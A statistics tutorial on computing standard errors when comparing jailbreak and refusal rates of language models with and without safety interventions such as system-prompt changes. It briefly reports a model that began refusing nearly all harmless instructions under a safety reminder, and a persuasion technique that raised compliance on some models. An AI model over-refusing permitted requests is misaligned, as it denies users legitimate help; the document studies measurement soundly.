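# Standard errors for randomised comparisons of AI safety interventions

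## What is compared, and what the standard error has to cover

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to a language model, or to the software around it, to alter how the model handles harmful requests. Examples include new system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message), input filters and new training methods. Developers usually judge an intervention by running a model with and without it on a set of prompts, counting how often the model refuses or complies, and subtracting one rate from the other. A second study of the same intervention would give a somewhat different result, because the set of prompts is finite and the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary across such repeated studies. Its size depends on what a second study would change and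 what it would keep the same, which researchers often don't specify.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a longer safety passage in its assistant's system prompt makes the assistant harder to jailbreak (to talk into complying with a request it would normally decline). An engineer collects 400 harmful prompts and runs each one ten times under the old system prompt and ten times under the new one. A second model reads the 8,000 responses and marks those that comply. The compliance rate is 20% under the old system prompt and 12% under the new one. The numbers are invented, but the set-up is ordinary.

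### Rates, effects and intervals

Such a comparison has a treated arm, which has the intervention, and a control arm, which does not. An output is one response to one prompt. The refusal rate is the share of outputs that decline the request, and the jailbreak rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share that comply with a harmful one. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight downloadable models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, dividing the number of violating responses to attack prompts by the number of all responses they scored. They could not always reproduce the rates in the papers that first described the attacks, partly because those papers define success differently. Some count any response that does not explicitly refuse, some require a substantive attempt at an answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful aim.

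Refusal and jailbreak rates need not add up to 100%, since a model can also ask what the user means or offer something safer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sorted outputs into six kinds of behaviour. Under the system prompts they tried, they labelled about a third of outputs as requests for clarification. Anyone calculating one rate from the other has to decide how to count such outputs.

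To define the effect of an intervention, statisticians give every unit two potential outcomes, the result it would show in the treated arm and the result it would show in the control arm. Here the unit is a prompt, and because outputs vary from one run to the next, its potential outcomes are best thought of as probabilities. Write $p_i(1)$ for the probability that prompt $i$ jailbreaks the model with the intervention and $p_i(0)$ for the probability without it. The effect on that prompt is

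$$\tau_i = p_i(1) - p_i(0),$$

and the average effect over $n$ prompts is the mean of the $\tau_i$. If each prompt goes to one arm only, the data never show both potential outcomes of the same prompt, and the analyst has to estimate the average effect from the difference between two groups of prompts. The engineer above ran everything both ways and can estimate each $\tau_i$ directly, if roughly, from ten outputs a side.

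The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the study. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% confidence interval, if the sample is large enough for the estimate to be roughly normal. Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated studies. If intervals labelled 95% have a coverage of 80%, they are too narrow, but a reader cannot tell this from a single interval.

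More data do not necessarily fix this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell as the number of items grew. Adding items narrows the interval but does not reduce the error from using one particular judge and one particular wording.

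### What could have come out differently

"Over repetitions of the study" is the part of the definition that does the work. In a comparison of safety interventions, at least five things could differ from one repetition to the next:

- Which prompts the engineer chose. Someone else, or the same engineer in another week, would have collected a different 400.
- Which arm each unit got. When a coin toss sends each prompt to one arm, the harder prompts can pile up on one side.
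- Which output the model produced. A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth.
- Which training run produced the model. The same training method with another random seed gives another model, with its own weak spots.
- How the judge labelled the output. The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an output is a refusal or a jailbreak, and another judge, or the same one on another occasion, may decide differently.

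*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses "prediction noise" for the variation between a model's answers to one question, "data noise" for the variation that comes from having a finite sample of questions, and "total noise" for the sum of the two. An analyst can measure prediction noise by changing the seed and asking the question again. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review for a 2026 machine-learning conference, adds hardware and the environment in which an AI agent acts as further sources of randomness. Hardware can still cause variation when the sampling temperature is set to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable next word. Messing cites work in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points across runs.

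Messing had three judge models score 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and disagreements between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Three judges are few for estimating such a share, though all judge-related terms together accounted for between 68% and 83% of the variance whichever judge Messing left out. These figures are for the safety score itself. In a comparison of two arms, a judge that is equally lenient in both shifts both rates but barely changes their difference, so the choice of judge should matter less unless the intervention changes the style of the outputs and the judge reacts to style.

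Not every source on the list applies to every study. The company in the example changes only the system prompt of a single model, so variation between training runs doesn't affect the comparison. Nor does variation from random assignment, because the company ran every prompt under both system prompts. The list is meant for use before choosing a formula, since most standard error formulas cover only one or two of these sources.

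### Why outputs go together

The engineer's 4,000 outputs in each arm are not independent. Suppose that 100 of the 400 prompts wrap the harmful request in a role-play story and that each of these succeeds half the time under the old system prompt, while the other 300 ask plainly and succeed 10% of the time. The jailbreak rate is then 20%, as observed. Ten outputs for a role-play prompt will contain about five jailbreaks, and ten outputs for a plain prompt about one. Outputs for the same prompt are therefore correlated, because knowing one helps to predict the others.

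If the 4000 outputs were independent, the standard error of the 20% would be $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 4000}$, or 0.63 percentage points. If the 400 prompts are a sample from a larger supply with the same mix, the correct value is $\sqrt{(0.03 + 0.13/10)/400} = 0.0104$, or 1.04 points. Here 0.03 is the variance between prompts and 0.13 is the average variance within a prompt. Only the within-prompt part is divided by 10, because sampling the same prompt repeatedly doesn't reduce the variance between prompts.

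The same thing happens with anything else that outputs share. Prompts built from one jailbreak template succeed or fail together, because a model that has learned to recognise the template will refuse most of them. Paraphrases of one question behave likewise, and for this reason the analysis in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions and not single paraphrases when it estimates uncertainty. A judge that mistakes the format of a template for compliance will make that mistake on every output in the format. And all outputs of one trained model share its training run: if the run happened to end in a lenient model, a million further prompts will measure the leniency of that model very exactly and reveal nothing about the next run. (Whether a given kind of sharing calls for a correction depends on the design and on the target,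 and is not simply a matter of finding correlation in the data.)

Studies with very large numbers of outputs are the most prone to this problem. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a chi-square test on 2,420,427 pooled responses to check whether the mix of behaviours differs between types of system prompt. The test assumes independent observations, but the responses come from 13 models and at most 3,370 distinct requests, so the p-value is far too small. Their conclusion that the mix differs is probably still right, because some of the shifts are large. For example, the rate at which models give precedence to higher-ranking instructions rose from 1.32% to 9.12% under system prompts written for that purpose.

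### Effects that differ from prompt to prompt

An intervention has heterogeneous effects when $\tau_i$ differs between prompts. Suppose the new system prompt in the example warns specifically against role-play. It cuts the jailbreak probability of each of the 100 role-play prompts from 50% to 18% and leaves each of the 300 plain ones at 10%. The average effect is minus 8 percentage points, but the effect is minus 32 points for each role-play prompt and zero for each plain one.

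Real interventions behave like this, and the clearest evidence at the level of single prompts comes from an experiment on persuasion. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine models 60 questions that call for a negative verdict on some class of institutions, such as which one deserves a particular accusation. Each question was asked both on its own and right after the model had refused a much larger request, an old technique from social psychology. With ten outputs per question and condition, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5 and fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect was larger on Opus 5 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro for 50 of the 60 questions. It also varied widely between questions within a model. Some of that variation must be noise, since ten outputs give only a rough estimate of a rate, but Jordan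 finds that most of it comes from real differences between questions. The technique is not a safety intervention, but like a system prompt, it is a change of context that affects refusals.

Maple and colleagues compared how often models gave unsafe responses to 264 plain prompts and to the same prompts in jailbreak form, so the treatment is the attack. It raised the unsafe rate by 7.57 points overall, but the effect varied by category of harm. The rate rose by 15.11 points for violent crimes and 14.20 for indiscriminate weapons, and fell by 2.64 points for sexual content. Some of this spread arises because a category in which plain prompts already produce many unsafe responses has less room to get worse. Some of it must be chance, because each category has only 24 prompts, tested on eight models, and the baseline rate of 1.56% for violent crimes corresponds to three unsafe responses out of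 192. Neither explanation easily accounts for a gap of more than 17 points between the two extremes.

Differences between models are the best documented, and several studies found them with actual safety prompts. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports how often models that can call a retrieval tool accept harmful requests, with and without a standard safety warning in the system prompt, on 296 harmful requests:

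| Model | Without warning | With warning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 67.2% | 82.4% | +15.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48.6% | 43.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 75.0% | −13.9 |

If the two arms are treated as separate samples, the standard error is roughly 3.5 points for the smaller Qwen model and 3.1 for Llama, so sampling error does not explain the opposite signs. It could explain the change of −4.7 points on the larger Qwen model, where the standard error, calculated the same way, is about 4.1.

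*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, shows a milder version of the pattern. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the safety score by between −0.3 (GPT-5.2 Pro) and +5.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2). The paper explains the small drop by saying that extra instructions can confuse a model that is already careful, but a change of a few tenths of a point may well be due to chance. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a safety reminder slightly lowered the average rate of violations, but one model, medgemma-4b-it, began refusing nearly all harmless instructions as well. If the test had used only harmful prompts, the reminder would have seemed to work very well for that model.

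All 13 models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested were more willing to refuse under system prompts that stress refusal than under ones that stress answering. However, a system prompt only sometimes made a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The sign of an effect therefore doesn't always change between models, but the data have repeatedly contradicted the assumption that all models share one effect.

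Whether the effect is the same for every prompt also matters for the standard error. If the new system prompt lowered the jailbreak probability of every prompt by exactly 8 points, the average effect would be the same whichever prompts the engineer had collected. If the effect is minus 32 points on role-play prompts and zero on plain ones, the average depends on how many of the prompts are role-play. A fresh draw of 400 prompts from a supply in which a quarter are role-play would contain 100 of them, give or take about nine, and a difference of nine changes the average effect by 0.7 points. Running each prompt a thousand times would not remove that uncertainty. In a design that splits the prompts between the arms, effects that vary across prompts also tend to make outcomes more spread out in one arm than in the other, and formulas that assume a common variance then give the wrong standard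 error.

### What the result is about

Whether those 0.7 points belong in the standard error depends on the target, or estimand, which is the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. Two decisions largely determine the estimand.

The prompts in a comparison can be the whole set of interest or a sample from a larger one. If a company must show that its assistant withstands a fixed list of 400 forbidden requests, those 400 are the whole set. If it wants to know what will happen when strangers start attacking the assistant, the prompts it tests are a sample, because the set of interest includes prompts nobody has written yet.

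*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, names the two cases. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. These terms refer to right and wrong answers, but the same distinction applies to jailbreak rates. The benchmark effect of an intervention is then the average of $\tau_i$ over the prompts in the study, and the generalized effect is the average over the larger population that the prompts represent.

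The estimate is the same for both, minus 8 points in the example, and the standard errors are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the sampling of answers. Applied to the differences between two arms, with $n$ prompts and $K$ outputs per prompt in each arm, the split reads

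$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right),$$

where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average over prompts of $p_i(1)[1-p_i(1)] + p_i(0)[1-p_i(0)]$, the variance that single outputs contribute. The whole expression belongs to the generalized effect. For the benchmark effect the term $\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i)$ drops out, since a repetition of the study would use the same prompts with the same effects. In the example $\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i)$ is 0.0192 and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is 0.2344, which gives, in percentage points:

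| Outputs per prompt and arm | Standard error, benchmark effect | Standard error, generalized effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.69 |

With ten outputs per prompt, the 95% interval runs from −9.5 to −6.5 for the benchmark effect and from −10.0 to −6.0 for the generalized effect. Each interval is correct for the effect it estimates. With a single output per prompt, the choice of target barely affects the interval, because the noise of single outputs is much larger than any other source of error. The difference grows as the engineer samples more outputs. With unlimited outputs, the engineer would know the effect on these 400 prompts exactly, but the effect on the next 400 only to within about a point.

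Using the wrong standard error can mislead in either direction. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, compares methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The textbook standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores over the square root of their number, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences in difficulty between fixed questions as if they were chance. NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. An intervention can in the same way have a significant effect on a benchmark and no significant generalized effect. (Mixed models, which describe the variation between questions explicitly, can narrow the generalized interval at the price of more assumptions.)

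Most readers of a jailbreak rate will take it as a statement about future prompts, so the generalized effect is the natural target for them. But hardly anyone draws prompts at random. Miller's analysis relies heavily on the assumption that the questions come from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population. Maple and colleagues say that their prompts are not a random sample of each category of harm, because they screened candidates by how several models responded to them and people then reviewed what was left. At best, such a set represents the prompts that would have passed the same screening.

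Jordan shows how far that can be from the population a reader has in mind. On the 60 purpose-built questions, first making a larger request, which the model refused, raised Opus 5's compliance by 36.5 points (95% interval 28.2 to 45.0). On public benchmark requests that the same model sometimes refused, compliance fell by 13.3 points. The interval fairly describes the uncertainty for questions like the purpose-built ones, but the benchmark result is far outside it. A standard error for a generalized effect should therefore be accompanied by a statement of which prompts it generalizes to.

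The other decision is whether the claim is about particular models or about a training method. "The new system prompt lowers the jailbreak rate of this assistant" is about one model, which the company can sample as often as it likes. "Fine-tuning on refusals lowers jailbreak rates" is about a training method, so the two models in the study, one with the fine-tuning and one without, are a sample of one from each arm. The 8,000 outputs would be plenty for a claim about those two models, but a claim about the method also depends on how much the result would change with another training run, and no formula can estimate that variation from them.

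Claims that a system prompt works on language models in general are even harder to support, because researchers choose models for their importance or price rather than sampling them from a population. Messing therefore treats the models in an evaluation as fixed and recommends reporting how results vary between them. Such reporting seems the minimum, given the opposite signs in the tool-use study.

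### Designs and units of assignment

What remains is to establish what, if anything, the researchers randomised. The unit of assignment is the thing that goes at random into one arm or the other, and it is often larger than the output or even the prompt:

| Design | Unit of assignment |
|---|---|
| Each prompt goes to one arm | The prompt, with all its outputs |
| Each jailbreak template or attack method goes to one arm | The template or method, with all prompts built from it |
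| Each user of a live system sees one version | The user, with all their conversations |
| A training method produces several models per arm | The training run, with everything its model outputs |
| Every prompt runs under both arms | None across prompts |

The experiments by Jordan, Gupta and Tanwisuth, Maple and colleagues, and the engineer all use the last design. It is natural for language models because, unlike a patient in a clinical trial, a model can receive both the treatment and the placebo with no memory of either. Each prompt appears in both arms rather than being randomly assigned to one, so the arms cannot differ by chance in how hard their prompts are. With the model and the judge held fixed, the remaining chance variation comes from which prompts the researchers collected and which outputs the model happened to produce. For the benchmark effect, it comes only from the outputs.

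## When each prompt is randomly assigned to one arm

Researchers cannot always run a prompt under both arms. A company that tries out a new system prompt on live traffic answers each incoming request once, under either the old version or the new one. Human attackers who improvise over a long conversation cannot repeat it word for word against a second model. In these cases a random draw sends each prompt to one arm, and the standard error has to allow for an uneven split of easy and hard prompts. (Requests from the same user go together and need cluster-robust methods, which come later.)

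### The variance of the difference

Suppose researchers have $N$ prompts, pick $N_1$ of them at random for the treated arm and keep the other $N_0$ as controls. Statisticians call this complete randomisation. Suppose also, for the moment, that the model always gives the same response to the same prompt in the same arm. Let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if prompt $i$ jailbreaks the model when the intervention is in place and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same outcome without the intervention. The effect of the intervention on prompt $i$ is $\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Only the assignment varies from one repetition of the study to the next.

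Let $Z_i$ be 1 for a treated prompt and 0 for a control. The difference between the two observed rates is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_i Z_i Y_i(1) - \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_i (1-Z_i) Y_i(0) = \sum_i Z_i c_i - \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_i Y_i(0),$$

where $c_i = Y_i(1)/N_1 + Y_i(0)/N_0$ is a fixed number for each prompt. The final sum does not depend on the assignment. The rest is the total of the $c_i$ over $N_1$ prompts drawn without replacement from $N$. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the variance of such a total: $N_1N_0/N$ times the variance of $c_i$ across all $N$ prompts. Multiplying out gives

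$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{N_0}{N_1}S_1^2 + \frac{N_1}{N_0}S_0^2 + 2S_{10}\right),$$

where $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ are the variances of $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ across all $N$ prompts and $S_{10}$ is their covariance, each with $N-1$ in the denominator. The variance of the effects is $S_\tau^2 = S_1^2 + S_0^2 - 2S_{10}$. Using this to replace $S_{10}$ leads to the form that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1923, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) proves in the same way:

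$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) = S_1^2/N_1 + S_0^2/N_0 - S_\tau^2/N.$$

$S_1^2/N_1$ is the variance that the treated rate would have if the treated prompts came from a very large supply, and $S_0^2/N_0$ is the same for the control rate. Subtracting $S_\tau^2/N$ implies that the estimate varies less when the effects differ more. This happens because the two arms divide one fixed set of prompts. If the same prompts are dangerous with and without the intervention, a treated arm that receives many of them by chance has too high a rate, and the control arm, left with fewer, has too low a rate. Both errors move the difference in the same direction. If the prompts that would succeed in one arm would tend to fail in the other, the errors partly cancel.

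*A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates an experiment with 100 units, 60 of them treated, and changes only which treated outcome is paired with which control outcome. The variance of the estimate was 0.036 when the pairing made the effect the same for every unit, 0.020 when the pairing was random, and 0.007 when the highest treated outcomes were paired with the lowest control outcomes.

### Neyman's estimator

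Researchers can estimate $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ from the two arms, but they cannot estimate $S_\tau^2$, which depends on both potential outcomes of the same prompt. Suppose the jailbreak rate is 20% in the control arm and 5% in the treated arm. The intervention may have stopped jailbreaks on 15% of the prompts and caused none, in which case $S_\tau^2$ is about 0.13. It may also have stopped jailbreaks on the full 20% and caused new ones on a different 5%, in which case $S_\tau^2$ is about 0.23. Both cases give the same jailbreak rates in the two arms, so researchers cannot distinguish them however many prompts they test.

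Neyman's answer was to leave the term out. His estimator is

$$\hat V = \frac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{N_0},$$

where $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the sample variances in the two arms. On average it exceeds the true variance by $S_\tau^2/N$, which cannot be negative. Statisticians call such an estimator conservative, because in large samples its 95% intervals contain the true effect at least 95% of the time. In the simulation above, $\hat V$ averaged 0.036 under all three pairings. Coverage was 94.7% with constant effects, 98.9% with random pairing and 100% with opposite pairing.

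If the researchers sample several outputs for each prompt, $Y_i$ becomes the share of them that are jailbreaks. $N_1$ and $N_0$ still count prompts.

An interval that is too wide can be unsafe when the outcome is a side effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of a drug trial, where a conservative analysis of side effects can lead doctors to overlook real harm. The usual side effect of a safety intervention is more refusals of harmless requests. If the interval is too wide, an analyst may read "not significant" as "no increase" and overlook them.

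$\hat V$ has no bias in two cases, one of which is when the intervention has the same effect on every prompt. Ding and Dasgupta (2015) point out in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* that this condition is extreme for fixed yes-or-no outcomes, because the intervention must change no outcomes, change every prompt from success to failure, or change every prompt from failure to success.

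The case that matters more in practice is when the $N$ prompts are a random sample from a very large population and the target is the generalized effect. The average effect in the sample then varies around the population average with variance $S_\tau^2/N$. Adding this variance cancels the $S_\tau^2/N$ that the formula subtracted. Aronow, Green and Lee (2014), in *Sharp Bounds on the Variance in Randomized Experiments*, reach the same result by letting the population grow while the sample stays the same size, which makes the covariance term vanish. Neyman's estimator is therefore correct for the generalized effect and conservative for the benchmark effect.

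The analysis above assumes that every prompt had the same chance of treatment, which may not hold on live systems with routing rules. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *Design-Based Uncertainty for Quasi-Experiments*, let the chance differ between units and find that the usual robust standard errors remain valid in large samples but can be too large, even when the treatment has the same effect on every unit. A worse problem is that the estimate itself is biased if the units more likely to be treated would have had unusually high or low outcomes without treatment.

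### What regression software reports

Many analysts get the same difference between the two rates from the coefficient in a least-squares regression of the outcome on a treatment indicator. They still have to choose a standard error. Robust standard errors are calculated from each arm's own squared residuals. These residuals are slightly too small because each arm's mean is fitted to the same data, and the versions HC0 to HC3 differ in how they correct for this.

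In an arm of $N_w$ prompts the squared residuals add up to $(N_w-1)s_w^2$. HC0 divides this sum by $N_w^2$. HC2 and HC3 use the leverage of an observation, a measure of how strongly it pulls the fitted value towards itself, which in this regression is $1/N_w$. HC2 divides each squared residual by one minus the leverage, and HC3 divides it by the square of that quantity. HC1 simply multiplies the whole HC0 variance by $N/(N-2)$, where 2 is the number of coefficients. The arms then contribute as follows:

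| Version | Variance from an arm of $N_w$ prompts | Relative to Neyman, five prompts in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| HC0 | $\frac{N_w-1}{N_w}\cdot\frac{s_w^2}{N_w}$ | 80% |
| HC1 | $\frac{N}{N-2}\cdot\frac{N_w-1}{N_w}\cdot\frac{s_w^2}{N_w}$ | 100% |
| HC2 | $\frac{s_w^2}{N_w}$ | 100% |
| HC3 | $\frac{s_w^2}{N_w-1}$ | 125% |

HC2 is identical to Neyman's estimator. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2021) credits this result to Samii and Aronow. HC1 equals Neyman's estimator only if the arms are the same size. With 10 treated prompts and 90 controls, HC1 gives the small arm 92% of the variance that Neyman's estimator does, and the large arm 101%. For yes-or-no outcomes, HC0 is the textbook formula $\hat p_w(1-\hat p_w)/N_w$, summed over the arms.

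HC2 is the natural default because its only bias comes from deliberately leaving out $S_\tau^2/N$. HC0 adds a downward bias, which can make the standard error too small when effects are nearly constant, and HC3 adds a further upward bias. With hundreds of prompts, the choice between them makes little difference. On earnings data from a job-training experiment, *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports standard errors of 669.3 dollars with HC0 and 671.0 dollars with HC2. The ordinary, non-robust regression standard error is 632.9 dollars.

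### The error from pooling the variances

The ordinary standard error is based on the assumption that outcomes have the same variance in both arms, so its formula pools the squared residuals to estimate a single variance. This assumption usually fails when an intervention lowers the jailbreak rate, because a yes-or-no outcome with rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$.

Suppose that 800 treated prompts have a jailbreak rate of 5% and 200 controls have a rate of 20%. Neyman's estimator gives

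$$\hat V = \frac{0.05\times 0.95}{799} + \frac{0.20\times 0.80}{199} = 0.000059 + 0.000804 = 0.000863,$$

and the standard error is its square root, 2.9 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the control arm, which is both smaller and more variable. The pooled variance is $(800 \times 0.0475 + 200 \times 0.16)/998 = 0.0701$. Multiplying it by $1/800 + 1/200$ and taking the root gives 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the effect of −15 points runs from −20.8 to −9.2 with Neyman's standard error and from −19.1 to −10.9 with the pooled one. If Neyman's value is right, the pooled interval covers the truth only about 84% of the time.

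Pooling errs in the other direction if the arm sizes change places:

| Treated, at 5% | Controls, at 20% | Neyman (points) | Pooled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 2.94 | 2.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 200 | 800 | 2.10 | 2.93 |

The pattern has a simple explanation. In large samples the pooled formula is close to $s_1^2/N_0 + s_0^2/N_1$, so it divides each arm's variance by the size of the other arm. With arms of equal size the mistake has no effect. Unequal arms are common on live systems, however, where a company may show a new version to only a small share of users at first and to most of them later. (The usual two-sample test for proportions, which calculates one jailbreak rate from both arms together, also gives 2.1 points in the case of 800 and 200. That is reasonable for testing whether the two rates are equal, but not for an interval around a difference of 15 points.)

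### Sharper bounds and their limits

Neyman's estimator in effect puts $S_\tau^2$ at zero. The data often rule that out. If fixed responses give rates of 5% and 20%, the intervention must have changed the outcome of at least 15% of the prompts and cannot have changed all of them. Ding and Dasgupta turn this into a lower bound for yes-or-no outcomes,

$$\frac{S_\tau^2}{N} \ge \frac{|\tau|(1-|\tau|)}{N-1},$$

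which holds with equality if the intervention only ever prevents jailbreaks or only ever causes them. They subtract the estimated bound from Neyman's variance. In their example, 15 of 20 treated units and 5 of 20 controls have a positive outcome, and the variance falls from 0.020 to 0.013, or by 32%. With 500 prompts in each arm of the example above, the standard error would fall from 2.04 to 1.70 points. Ding and Dasgupta warn that subtracting the bound can understate the variance in small samples.

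Aronow and colleagues bound the variance for any numerical outcome, such as a harm score from 0 to 10. The covariance $S_{10}$ is unknown, but it is largest when the highest treated and highest control outcomes belong to the same prompt, the two second-highest outcomes belong to the same prompt, and so on. They therefore sort the outcomes in each arm, match them by rank and put the resulting covariance into the variance formula. This gives the smallest upper bound on the variance that is possible without further information.

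They tried it on an experiment in which 1,561 people received one of two versions of a fundraising call. The variance estimate was 7% lower than Neyman's, a reduction that would otherwise have required over 100 more people. In simulations based on the same data, the sharper intervals were too narrow when the call had no effect on anyone, with coverage of 93.7%, against 95.2% with Neyman's estimator. The intervals were wide enough in two simulations where the effect varied between people, with coverage of 95.4% and 96.0%, against 96.7% and 97.4% with Neyman's. *Sharp variance estimator and causal bootstrap in stratified randomized experiments* (2024) extends the method to stratified designs and also finds that the intervals tend to be too narrow in finite samples. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) extends it to regression adjustment.

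All of these bounds treat each unit's outcomes as fixed, but a language model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Aronow and colleagues note at the end of their paper that random outcomes add to the total variance. Working out the effect on a jailbreak study takes a short derivation, which is original to this report.

Let $\tau_i = p_i(1) - p_i(0)$ again be the change in the jailbreak probability of prompt $i$, and let the target be the average of these changes over the $N$ prompts. Imagine that the model produces one output for every prompt in each arm, independently from prompt to prompt, although the researchers see only one of the two. Write $D_i$ for the difference between the two realised outcomes, which is −1, 0 or 1, and $\bar v$ for the average over prompts of the variance of $D_i$. Once the outputs exist, only the assignment is random, and Neyman's formula applies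 with $S_D^2$, the variance of the realised differences. But the average of the $D_i$ also varies around the target, with variance $\bar v/N$. Adding the two sources gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{E(S_1^2)}{N_1} + \frac{E(S_0^2)}{N_0} - \frac{E(S_D^2)}{N} + \frac{\bar v}{N}.$$

The realised differences are spread out partly because the probabilities change by different amounts and partly because single outputs are random, so $E(S_D^2) = S_\tau^2 + \bar v$. The two terms with $\bar v$ cancel:

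$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{E(S_1^2)}{N_1} + \frac{E(S_0^2)}{N_0} - \frac{S_\tau^2}{N}.$$

The formula has the same form as before, but $S_\tau^2$ is now the variance of the changes in probability. Ding and Dasgupta's bound applies to $S_D^2$, which exceeds $S_\tau^2$ by $\bar v$, so analysts cannot validly subtract it. If the intervention lowers the jailbreak probability of every prompt from 20% to 5%, $S_\tau^2$ is zero and there is nothing to subtract. With 500 prompts in each arm, an analyst who subtracts the bound anyway reports a standard error of 1.70 percentage points instead of 2.04, and the 95% interval covers the true effect only about 90% of the time.

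The error is smaller in the running example, where the new system prompt helps only against role-play prompts. If the engineer splits the 400 prompts evenly and samples one output for each, the true standard error for the benchmark effect is 3.58 points. Neyman's estimator gives about 3.64. Subtracting the binary bound lowers this to about 3.4, below the true value, because the amount subtracted is nearly four times $S_\tau^2/N$.

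Azriel, Krieger and Kapelner (2026) study this same setting in *Optimal Designs with Robust Inference for Binary Treatment Effects*. Each unit has a fixed probability of success in each arm, and the outcomes are random. Their exact variance for arms of equal size agrees with the derivation. They show that no unbiased variance estimator exists here either. They also extend an older improvement for binary outcomes by Robins, which assumes fixed outcomes, and then apply it to random ones.

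A sharper bound does not help with the generalized effect, because Neyman's estimator does not overestimate the variance there. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) warns that standard errors built on improved bounds are generally too small if the units are a sample from a larger population. The bounds are therefore useful when the list of prompts is fixed and the model's outputs are fully reproducible, a rare combination in practice. Researchers in other fields also seldom use them, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, because they are more complicated than a robust regression and valid in fewer situations.

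### Random assignment within harm categories

Researchers can reduce the true variance, not just its estimate, by stratifying, which means sorting the prompts into groups such as categories of harm and randomising separately within each group. If half the weapons prompts and half the fraud prompts go to each arm, a difference in difficulty between the two topics affects both arms equally.

The estimate is the difference in rates within each stratum, averaged with weights $\pi_k$, the share of all prompts that belong to stratum $k$. Each stratum is a small experiment of its own, so the variance estimator is

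$$\hat V_S = \sum_k \pi_k^2\left(\frac{s_{k1}^2}{N_{k1}} + \frac{s_{k0}^2}{N_{k0}}\right),$$

with the sample variances and arm sizes of each stratum. The weights matter when the treated share differs between strata. If most of the fraud prompts are treated and most of the weapons prompts are controls, a plain difference between the two overall rates mixes up the effect of the intervention with the difference between the topics.

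In the running example the natural strata are role-play and plain prompts, though two categories of harm with the same jailbreak rates would give the same numbers. Suppose again that half of each group goes to each arm:

| Outputs per prompt | Complete randomisation, true standard error | Complete randomisation, Neyman | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.58 | 3.64 | 3.42 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.08 |

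The values are in percentage points, and the true standard error and stratification columns refer to the benchmark effect. Stratifying removes the variance from an uneven split of easy and hard prompts between the arms. This variance is a small part of the total with one output per prompt, but nearly half with ten. The stratified estimator is also free of Neyman's bias in this example, because the effect is constant within each group.

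The stratified standard error of 1.08 points is too small for the generalized effect, because the share of role-play prompts would vary from sample to sample. Adding the variance of the stratum effects divided by $N$, here $0.0192/400$, to the squared standard error raises the standard error to 1.29 points. Complete randomisation gives 1.65 points for the same effect. The company doesn't need to add this term if it wants the effect for a stated mix of categories.

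Stratification rarely does harm, but strata that do not predict the outcome do not reduce the variance and can slightly increase it in small samples. The formula requires at least two prompts per arm in every stratum, a condition that a benchmark with 24 prompts in each category of harm easily meets. Many small strata can work as well as a few large ones. In a simulation with 50 strata of eight units each, *A First Course in Causal Inference* finds an average estimated variance of 0.00147 against a true value of 0.00144.

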